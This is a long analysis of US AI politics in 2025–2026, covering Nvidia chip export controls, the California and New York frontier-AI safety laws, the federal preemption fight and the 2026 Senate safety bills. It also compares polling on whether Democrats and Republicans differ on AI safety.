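Nvidia argues that export controls reduce its sales and help Huawei. Fortune (2025) reported that China provided 17% of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025. In its view, Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips while programmers learn to use its software. Eventually Huawei could compete with Nvidia in other countries too. Huang argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

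This is a serious objection, because controls that slow China for five years could leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Someone who expects AI to determine the balance of military power within two or three years will accept a stronger Huawei in 2032, but someone who expects decades of ordinary competition may not.

The H200 sales give some evidence for both sides. In September Nvidia said its licences had attracted little interest, as one would expect if China had already turned to its own chips. But official discouragement could also explain the low interest, and the later $2.4 billion in sales suggests that many Chinese companies still wanted the chips when they could get them.

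Smuggling also suggests that Chinese chips are worse, since few people would pay a smuggler for an American chip if a local one were just as good. But it also means that some buyers evade the controls. Advanced chips have reached China through third countries, and the Trump administration has tried to stop this for Nvidia's B200, according to Roll Call. We can't infer from the smuggling alone how much computing power China gains from it, or how much more China would have without the controls.

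Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. A company in Shanghai can train a model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre without bringing a chip into China. In 2023 Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi asked the Biden administration to consider this gap. Three years later Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was still citing reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

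### The bills in Congress

The main proposals to tighten the controls have Republican sponsors in the Senate, and Democrats support them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks (Republican) | Block sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, a generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (Republican); Bill Foster (Democrat) in the House | Require location tracking on advanced chips, and make exporters report chips that go astray |
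| Chip-making equipment bill | Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch (Republicans); Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim (Democrats) | Press allies to restrict the sale of chip-making machines, and apply American controls to their companies if they refuse |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 to approve a version of the tracking bill. Industry groups objected that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would put off foreign customers. Nvidia had privately told Foster that tracking was technically possible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. This suggests the bill's requirement is feasible, though customers might still distrust a chip that reports its location.

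Some conservatives outside Congress also oppose the bills. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, a former Republican congressman urged Congress to keep the controls out of the annual defence bill (the National Defense Authorization Act) to protect the chip industry.

His side seems to be losing. On 3 December Scott agreed to add three export-control bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the defence bill. Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so adding measures to it is a good way to pass them when the White House might otherwise resist. But members may never vote on the chip controls separately.

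### Huang before the Senate

Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day. He had lost his job for less than two weeks in November after reports about his private life. These included a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials were investigating over smuggled chips. Intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes.

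*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Huang telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not acknowledged this before. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Still, Huang's admission makes it hard for Nvidia to dismiss reports of smuggling.

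Republicans questioned Jensen Huang as sharply as Democrats did. Ricketts doubted his credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board, while Trump had phoned Huang twice during his absence, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. The Republican-led committee also authorised a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he declined to appear on 17 December.

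The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42–0 vote is better evidence of agreement on policy than the hearing, since the scandal surely made it easier for senators to attack Huang. The vote came eight months before he lost his job, and Republicans such as McCaul had supported the controls since Biden's time. The main division is therefore within the Republican Party, between members of Congress who want to deny China chips and an administration that has been willing to allow some sales. The diffusion rule was an exception, because Nvidia and Trump's officials cast it as a Biden policy, but the rejection of that rule didn't spread to controls on China itself.

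Warren gave one reason for this at the hearing. She wants to rein in AI development generally, but she told the committee that "no matter your view of AI regulation", she had met no American who wanted China's military to use American AI (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott, who wants the United States to win the AI race, could support the same controls without accepting her other views on AI. Banks called the hearing the most bipartisan he had ever been part of (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

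## Do elected politicians divide by party over AI safety?

Chip controls also appeal to politicians who worry only about China, so bills that put safety duties on American developers are a better test of whether the parties disagree about AI safety. Several such bills were before Congress in September 2026, but none had enough support for a floor vote. The most useful voting records therefore come from the states, especially California, where many leading AI companies are based.

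### California's two attempts

In early 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of powerful models to take "reasonable care" to prevent "severe harm", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage. Fortune (2024) reported that developers would also have needed outside testing and a way to shut a model down. The bill addressed catastrophic risk but not bias or offensive output.

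The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, with seven members not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). This is weak evidence of agreement between the parties, because Democrats held about four-fifths of the 40 seats and the bill could have got 32 votes with hardly any Republican support. In the Assembly, a committee approved it along party lines, and the full chamber then passed it 48–16. Democrats held more than 60 of the 80 seats there, so at least a dozen of them did not vote for it.

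The best-known opponents of SB 1047 were Democrats too. KQED reported that California members of Congress Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna were helping the campaign against the bill, which Pelosi called "well-intentioned but ill informed". Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump that summer, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, another Democrat, vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether their use was risky. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener called the veto "a missed opportunity". Republicans had too few seats to stop the bill, so the decisive argument was among Democrats.

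Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, and Wiener used the group's work in a second bill, SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state laws, the law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The largest developers had already voluntarily promised much of what the law requires.

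In May 2025 the California Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53, with 27 Democrats and all ten Republicans in favour. But that version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the rules for frontier developers in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In September the Senate voted 29–8 for the amended bill, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The eight opponents were probably Republicans, and at least five of them must have voted for the earlier version, since only three senators had missed the first vote.

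One explanation is that Republicans objected to the new duties on private companies, much as they had in Colorado's insurance fight. They may also have noticed that the Trump administration was by then campaigning against state AI laws. The split wasn't complete, since the Republicans Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez were among the 59 Assembly members who voted yes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

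New York followed a similar course. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025) reports that two Democrats, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the RAISE Act. As first passed, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Both chambers had approved it by 12 June 2025, but Democrats control both, so its passage is weak evidence of Republicans' views.

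In both New York and California, Democratic legislators wanted stronger AI safety rules than a Democratic governor would accept. New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and Kathy Hochul does this with about one bill in seven, according to MultiState (2025). She signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53.

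### The fight over state laws

While California and New York were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington were trying to block them. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget bill, which the House passed 215–214 with no Democratic votes. Members were voting on the whole budget bill, though, rather than on AI alone. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no.

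On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Fifty-two Republicans and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for removal, and Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted against. This is the clearest bipartisan vote in American AI politics, but senators agreed less than the count suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed and the moratorium was going to fail anyway. Blackburn wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians. Other Republicans objected on principle to Washington overruling the states, and seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the idea. So a senator could vote to remove the moratorium without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

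Trump tried again on 11 December 2025, this time by executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it said might force models to give false answers. Trump used a complaint about content safeguards to attack state AI laws in general, including those on catastrophic risk.

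An executive order can't cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Trump's order put him in conflict with part of his own party. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quotes Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies complaining that the interests of David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser, were "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

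### Factions inside the parties

Both parties are divided internally, so several writers have tried to sort the people involved into smaller groups. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), updated three days after the November election, describes six. Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organizations adopt new technology, so the guide is a view from the left.

- The Tech Right, paid for by investors such as Marc Andreessen and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks regulation protects big companies and helps China. It wants one federal law to override the states.
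- The AI Safety faction, with money from Anthropic and some of its staff, thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for frontier developers.
- AI Populists, who include teachers' unions, tech workers and Democratic donors, care most about who controls AI. They want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry.
- MAGA Populists, named after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", are Republicans who distrust big technology companies and have turned against data centres.
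- The AI Ethics faction has influence, but it spent nothing on the election.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Only the two populist factions each belong clearly to one party. The Tech Right, despite its name, has separate funds for Democrats and Republicans, and so does the AI Safety faction. The guide describes donors and campaign groups better than legislators, who may take money from a faction without sharing its beliefs. Companies don't fit neatly into one faction either. At OpenAI, Brockman pays for the campaign against state regulation, while the company's leadership joined the calls for a slower pace in September 2026.

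Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* divides Republicans more simply, with Musk, Andreessen and their friends in Congress, such as Cruz, on one side and nationalists such as Greene and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon on the other. The two sides also fell out over immigration and the strikes on Iran, so their arguments about AI may partly reflect other disputes. The nationalists have a large audience but not necessarily much power. A group called Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but according to a source in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

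Democrats once seemed more united. In *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, Leicht argued that the left had not yet faced a major AI policy question it couldn't answer. It has since faced one, over whether to stop the development of more powerful systems altogether. Democrats also disagree about how hostile to be towards technology companies. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, Saunders discusses a report in which Dave Vorland, a former Biden official now at an industry-backed group, argues that attacking the companies has driven working-class voters and young men away from the party.

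### September 2026

In the second week of September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that one reason he gave was that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI then called for slower development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September.

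Trump dismissed concerns about AI safety, blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). On social media he called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But he added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and three months earlier his administration had used export law to force Fable 5 offline. Trump evidently accepts some government control of AI, as long as Congress doesn't write the rules.

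Sacks, who had left his White House post, told the companies that if they were worried, they should slow down themselves rather than get Washington to slow their competitors. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, agreed that the companies could "self-regulate" and warned that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

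Sacks has a point that any of these companies could delay its next model at any time. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and another company, perhaps a less careful one, releases the dangerous model anyway. That is a good reason to want a rule for every company, even one that might also help today's leading companies.

Some Republicans disagreed with Trump. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was already investigating AI's "existential risk". Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules. Tillis was retiring and Rogers needed votes in a swing state (he lost in November), so neither's position was typical of Republicans in Congress.

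Democratic leaders agreed that AI was an urgent issue but didn't agree on a plan. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the party in the House, called a meeting to discuss it, and Barack Obama privately urged Democrats to make AI a top priority. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), pause advanced development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Others wanted much milder measures, such as a Senate committee on AI with the power to demand documents.

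### The bills before Congress

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar draft | John Thune (Republican), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require large developers to publish safety frameworks; block state laws on AI development for three years |
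| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up a testing programme in the Energy Department that covers loss of control |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Sanders–Casar proposal | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development |

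The Sanders–Casar proposal, by far the most drastic, is the only one of the five without a Republican sponsor. But the others aren't all weak. Negotiators working on the draft by Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reported that they also considered letting the government block the release of some models, with a role for federal courts. That would be close to the licensing that Republicans had attacked as a threat to liberty, though the courts' role might make it easier to accept than the secret decisions of June.

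The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Overriding them gives the industry one set of rules, and safety advocates get a federal law in return, but many supporters of regulation think this gives up too much. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding the states if the federal standard is too weak. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, one safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

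On 16 September a coalition that included the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the left-leaning Public Citizen wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and the right of states to set stricter rules (ARI, 2026). The disagreement over state powers is less between Republicans and Democrats than between people who want national standards to be a minimum that states can exceed and people who want them to be the strictest rules allowed.

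Two weeks later the Thune–Klobuchar talks had stalled. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The committee could now take up the bill only after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress.

On 29 September, the White House announced an alternative to legislation, an accord under which AI companies would rely on their own safeguards, outside audits and oversight by company boards. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had started the discussions and circulated some of the language. The accord didn't create a regulator or rule out a later law. Republicans who preferred self-regulation could cite it, which perhaps made it easier for them not to act on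 the bills.

None of the five proposals had become law by early December. Any that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will expire, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Presidents, legislators and states

The party division is sharpest between Trump and the Democratic leadership. Trump called the warnings a hoax in the same week that Jeffries told Democrats to act urgently. Congressional leaders divide less clearly by party. Johnson sided with Trump, but Thune was negotiating a safety bill with a Democrat, and Jeffries cited Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work even though it had a Republican co-author and would block state laws.

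Among ordinary members of Congress, the evidence is mixed. Four of the five proposals have a sponsor from each party, but those eight sponsors are a tiny share of Congress's 535 voting members, and they may have sought a partner from the other party because such partners are rare. The NOTUS database of members' statements and bills, which covers far more people, showed a strongly partisan pattern. Statements also commit members to little. Until these bills reach a vote, nobody will know how many Republicans would defy Trump to pass one, or how many Democrats would accept limits on state laws in return.

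State officials divide by party on some questions but not others. California's Republicans mostly seem to have opposed SB 53 once it put duties on developers. Yet Republican governors defended the right of states to pass such laws, against a Republican president. Governors have an interest in keeping power in the states, so they may not support the laws themselves.

With the new Democratic majority, Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as head of the Commerce Committee. That makes a bill with weak federal standards and a broad ban on state laws less likely. A bill with stronger standards will still need Republican votes.

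## Do Democrats and Republicans disagree about AI safety?

Most voters in both parties think the government has done too little to regulate AI, so the public is less divided than Trump and Democratic leaders are. But the partisan gap in polls ranges from 1 point to 65. It tends to be smallest on questions about the technology and largest on questions about politicians.

The polls in the table have different kinds of sponsors. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organisation. The University of Pennsylvania ran the survey in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the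 University of Chicago. News companies sponsored the polls in *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) and *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (The Star, 2026), which reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey. The AI Policy Institute, which produced *AI Toplines* (2026), favours stricter rules.

| Subject | Answer (wording shortened) | Sponsor | Date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
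|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew | June 2025; 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | D +1 |
| Worry | AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | Annenberg | Feb–Mar 2026; 1,330 adults | 47% | 35% | D +12 |
| Worry | Worried about AI taking jobs in their household | Reuters/Ipsos | June 2026; 4,531 adults | 61% | 47% | D +14 |
| Policy | Put protecting the public before innovation | Fox News | May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | 83% | 77% | D +6 |
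| Policy | Support government tests for national security risks | AI Policy Institute | June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | 56% | 65% | R +9 |
| Policy | Prefer a formal review, like that for new drugs, to light-touch oversight | AI Policy Institute | Same poll | 76% | 64% | D +12 |
| Policy | Support export controls on AI for adversary nations | AI Policy Institute | Same poll | 61% | 72% | R +11 |
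| Policy | Prefer a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation | AI Policy Institute | Same poll | 73% | 56% | D +17 |
| Policy | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | Feb–Mar 2026; 1,330 adults | 77% | 53% | D +24 |
| Pace | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | Sept 2026; 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | D +22 |
| Trust | Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew | Mar 2025; 3,605 adults | 36% | 54% | R +18 |
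| Trust | Trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively | Pew | Same poll | 54% | 33% | D +21 |
| Trust | Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg | Feb–Mar 2026; 1,330 adults | 73% | 8% | D +65 |

Some of these gaps are more reliable than others. Ipsos (2026) gives a margin of error of under 3 points for each party in its large survey. The AI Policy Institute polled only about 350 people from each party, so by a rough calculation, a gap of less than 8 points in its poll could easily be due to chance. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party as members of it, but the AI Policy Institute doesn't.

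### Worry about AI

In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. About 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew's figures. By June 2025, Republican concern had fallen to about 50% and Democratic concern had risen to 51%. In the 2026 polls, Democrats are more worried. The AI Policy Institute asked a question much like Pew's in June 2026 and found that 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

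The change of president is a better explanation for the fall in Republican concern than for the rise in Democratic concern. Trump promotes AI, which may have reassured his supporters and made his opponents more suspicious. But Democratic concern had already risen from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while Biden was president.

The parties differ more on job loss than on loss of control. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats feared losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. AP-NORC found that similar shares of each party thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority. About 8 in 10 adults overall thought so, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

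Questions like these probably make the agreement look a little stronger than it is, because it is hard to oppose human control. The AI Policy Institute also suggested the worry to respondents by asking whether they agreed that there was "a serious risk of losing control" and that Congress should address it. When more than 80% of everyone agrees, there is also little room for a partisan gap. Still, Republicans could have disagreed if they saw loss of control as a Democratic scare story, and only 6% did.

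### Testing, bans and export controls

Which party is more supportive of a safety policy depends on how the policy is worded. The AI Policy Institute's poll asked about two similar policies, both of which would have officials examine a model before its general release. In the poll, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government tests for national security risks. For a review like the one for new drugs, support was 64% among Republicans and 76% among Democrats.

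Democrats may have been reacting to who was in charge. The question about tests described the federal government, which in June 2026 meant the Trump administration, as one that "has been working with major AI companies". Another question was about a review that "some White House officials" were considering, and 64% of Democrats supported it. When respondents were given a choice between compulsory and voluntary review, 70% of Democrats chose compulsory. Republican support stayed between 62% and 66% across all these versions.

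The format of the questions may be another reason. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed the tests, but they chose between the drug-style review and an approach that relied mostly on companies to test their own models. A Democrat who dislikes Trump's tests may still prefer a government review to trusting the companies.

Republicans preferred the drug-style review to light-touch oversight by 64% to 24%, even though the question mentioned critics' complaint about "red tape". The review is close to the licensing that David Sacks and other critics call a threat to innovation and liberty. The view that licensing threatens liberty is common among investors and some Republican politicians, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded most Republican voters.

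The 24-point gap in the Annenberg survey may overstate how much the parties disagree about regulation. Only 9% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans said there was too much of it, according to the full results in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The parties differed because 39% of Republicans said the government had done "about the right amount", compared with 14% of Democrats. Some of those Republicans may have been expressing confidence in Trump, who led the government at the time, and some Democrats who said "too little" may have been complaining about him.

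Democrats' general preference for regulation could also explain some of the gap, but not all of it, because the parties are closer on AI than on regulation in general. In November 2025, the progressive group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters what worried them more about regulating AI, and then asked the same about regulating business. In its *National AI Toplines* (2025), the parties differed by only 9 points on the most common answer about AI, but by more than 30 points on business in general.

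### The pace of AI and the lead over China

The 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too fast is one of the largest in the table among questions that don't name a politician or government. Competition with China probably explains part of it. AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put a high priority on competing with other countries and on economic growth, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm. A Republican can worry about AI and still think slowing down would be worse.

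Most Republicans accept slower AI development for the sake of safety when a question doesn't mention China. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Among Democrats, 88% said yes, as did 79% of Republicans.

In May 2026, Politico asked voters to choose between making AI safe, even if China develops it faster, and developing it as fast as possible to beat China (*Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda*, 2026). Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. These results resemble the division among Republican politicians, except that even the president's most committed supporters are evenly divided.

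*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that when Politico asked again in September, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind China. Some of those who opposed slowing down presumably think that a Chinese lead would be just as dangerous, or that an American slowdown wouldn't remove the risk. Others may have agreed that extinction was possible without giving it much thought.

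Poll results on whether Americans would accept falling behind China also depend on the exact wording, so people can find polls to support either answer. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might give China the lead.

### Trust in politicians and governments

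Which party has more trust in AI regulation depends on which government is regulating. In March 2025, Pew asked the same people whether they trusted the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States, while Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to trust the EU. Some Democrats may have known that the EU has stricter AI laws, but Trump had taken office two months earlier, and that probably affected the answers too.

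Annenberg went furthest by asking whether Harris would have done better than Trump on AI, and a question that names those two will divide the parties on almost any subject. The gap was 65 points, the smallest of the eight issues in the survey, and 22% of each party said she would have done about the same. Annenberg suggests that the smaller gap may reflect the novelty of AI as a political issue. But its full results show a gap of 66 points on lowering the cost of prescription drugs, which politicians have argued about for decades. The other six issues had gaps of 74 to 79 points.

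The partisan gap may grow as questions move from worry to policy, then to pace, and finally to trust in a particular leader. It's better to test this by comparing answers from the same people than by comparing polls, which differ in date, sample and wording. In the Annenberg survey, the gap grew from 12 points on AI's effect on the country to 24 on whether the government had done enough, and 65 on Harris and Trump. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the gap was 9 points on general concern and at most 17 on the main regulatory questions, but 76 on approval of Trump as president.

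The pattern is less clear in the middle. Some policy questions divide the parties less than questions about jobs do, and Republicans are more supportive than Democrats on two of them. The main question on pace produced a slightly smaller gap than Annenberg's question on the amount of regulation. Only questions about trust in a leader clearly fit the order, with much larger gaps than the rest. Trust in experts may also divide the parties more than other questions do. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) study concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, but found party differences in whether people trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

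Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 32% trusted Democrats more, 23% trusted Trump and Republicans more, and 44% trusted neither or weren't sure. On immigration, only 20% gave either of those last two answers. Navigator is a progressive project that advises on political messaging, but AP-NORC also found that "neither" was the most common answer, at 39%, and gave Democrats a lead of only 2 points.

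Polls that push people to choose a party make AI look more partisan. When Fox News (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, 51% said Democrats, 46% said Republicans, and hardly anyone was undecided. Among Republicans, 84% picked their own party. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a "significant advantage" for Democrats in September. If this lead lasts, voters could come to see AI as an issue Democrats handle better, as they already do with discrimination.

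### Did Republicans follow Trump?

*More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) contrasts Trump's "hoax" post of 14 September 2026 with the polls. The post was an unusually clear party cue. If Republicans followed it, they should have become more positive about AI soon afterwards.

Republicans' views of AI improved between Navigator's September poll, when 47% viewed it favourably and 48% unfavourably, and the poll of 1–5 October, when the figures were 54% and 39%. This returned them to about where they had been in December 2025, when the figures were 55% and 38%. The general public also became more favourable between September and October, though by less. Trump may have reassured some Republicans after a frightening few weeks, or September's figure may have been partly a fluke.

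Late in September Trump held a summit with AI companies and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", but 59% of Americans told Navigator they had heard little or nothing about it. Two weeks after the "hoax" post, the partisan gap on whether AI is developing too fast was 22 points, about the same as the gap Annenberg found on regulation in the spring. The questions differ, so this comparison could miss a modest change, but there is no sign of a sudden split.

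Republicans have disagreed with Trump about data centres, the buildings full of chips that run AI. At the end of August he wrote that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Two weeks later, the UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that Republicans opposed one in their own community by 52% to 18%. Even Trump's strongest supporters opposed it, by 42% to 25%. People can picture a data centre nearby and what it might do to their electricity bill, so they can form an opinion without cues from their party. Few voters can picture a safety test of a frontier model, so they may rely more on those cues when judging one.

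### Reputations of AI companies

Axios and the Harris Poll rate the reputations of 100 well-known companies each year. In 2024 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and in 2026 it was 12 points higher. The partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta and Musk's social network X also widened. These are points on a reputation score, so they aren't comparable with the percentage points in the table.

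Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, and the company ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. This is surprising, because Anthropic asks for regulation more than its rivals do and had clashed with the Trump administration that year. If Republicans generally disliked AI safety, we would expect them to think less of the company most closely associated with it.

Many Democrats and Republicans may not associate AI safety with the people who run AI companies. Navigator found that 83% of Americans didn't know who Dario Amodei was, although he runs Anthropic and had received heavy news coverage the previous month. Sam Altman of OpenAI was unfamiliar to 65%. Nearly everyone knew Elon Musk, who was unpopular overall but very popular with Republicans.

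Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm for AI may be reassuring Republicans, which could have raised OpenAI's score. Democrats may also have turned against AI companies because they fear for their jobs. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said people had long seen big technology companies as left-wing and that AI companies other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right". This is a change for OpenAI, which conservatives had accused of building a "woke" chatbot three years earlier.

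### Wording and sponsors

Sponsors choose the questions, and a sponsor with a cause will prefer questions that suit it. The AI Policy Institute asked about government oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. It published the full wording and usually gave the arguments on both sides, but news readers may see only one of the eight figures. The USA TODAY story in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, led with the 68% who preferred the drug-style review and didn't mention the lower figure for testing.

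The institute's summary describes partisan differences as "negligible", which is fair for the off switch but not for the whole poll. It also calls the 11-point gap on export controls the widest in the study, but the full results include the 17-point gap on a temporary ban. Campaigners use such results to lobby. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) quotes the AI Policy Network, which wants legislation, as saying that voters' message was "clear".

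A question can also contain a party cue. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also campaigns for safeguards, polled 750 Republican voters in May 2026 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). It told them that President Trump was considering a plan to let the government test AI systems for national security risks before release, and 77% supported the plan. A month later, the AI Policy Institute described similar tests without mentioning Trump, and 65% of Republicans supported them. Trump's name may have added some support, but it is impossible to say how much, because the AI Policy Institute also told people what critics said and ARI didn't.

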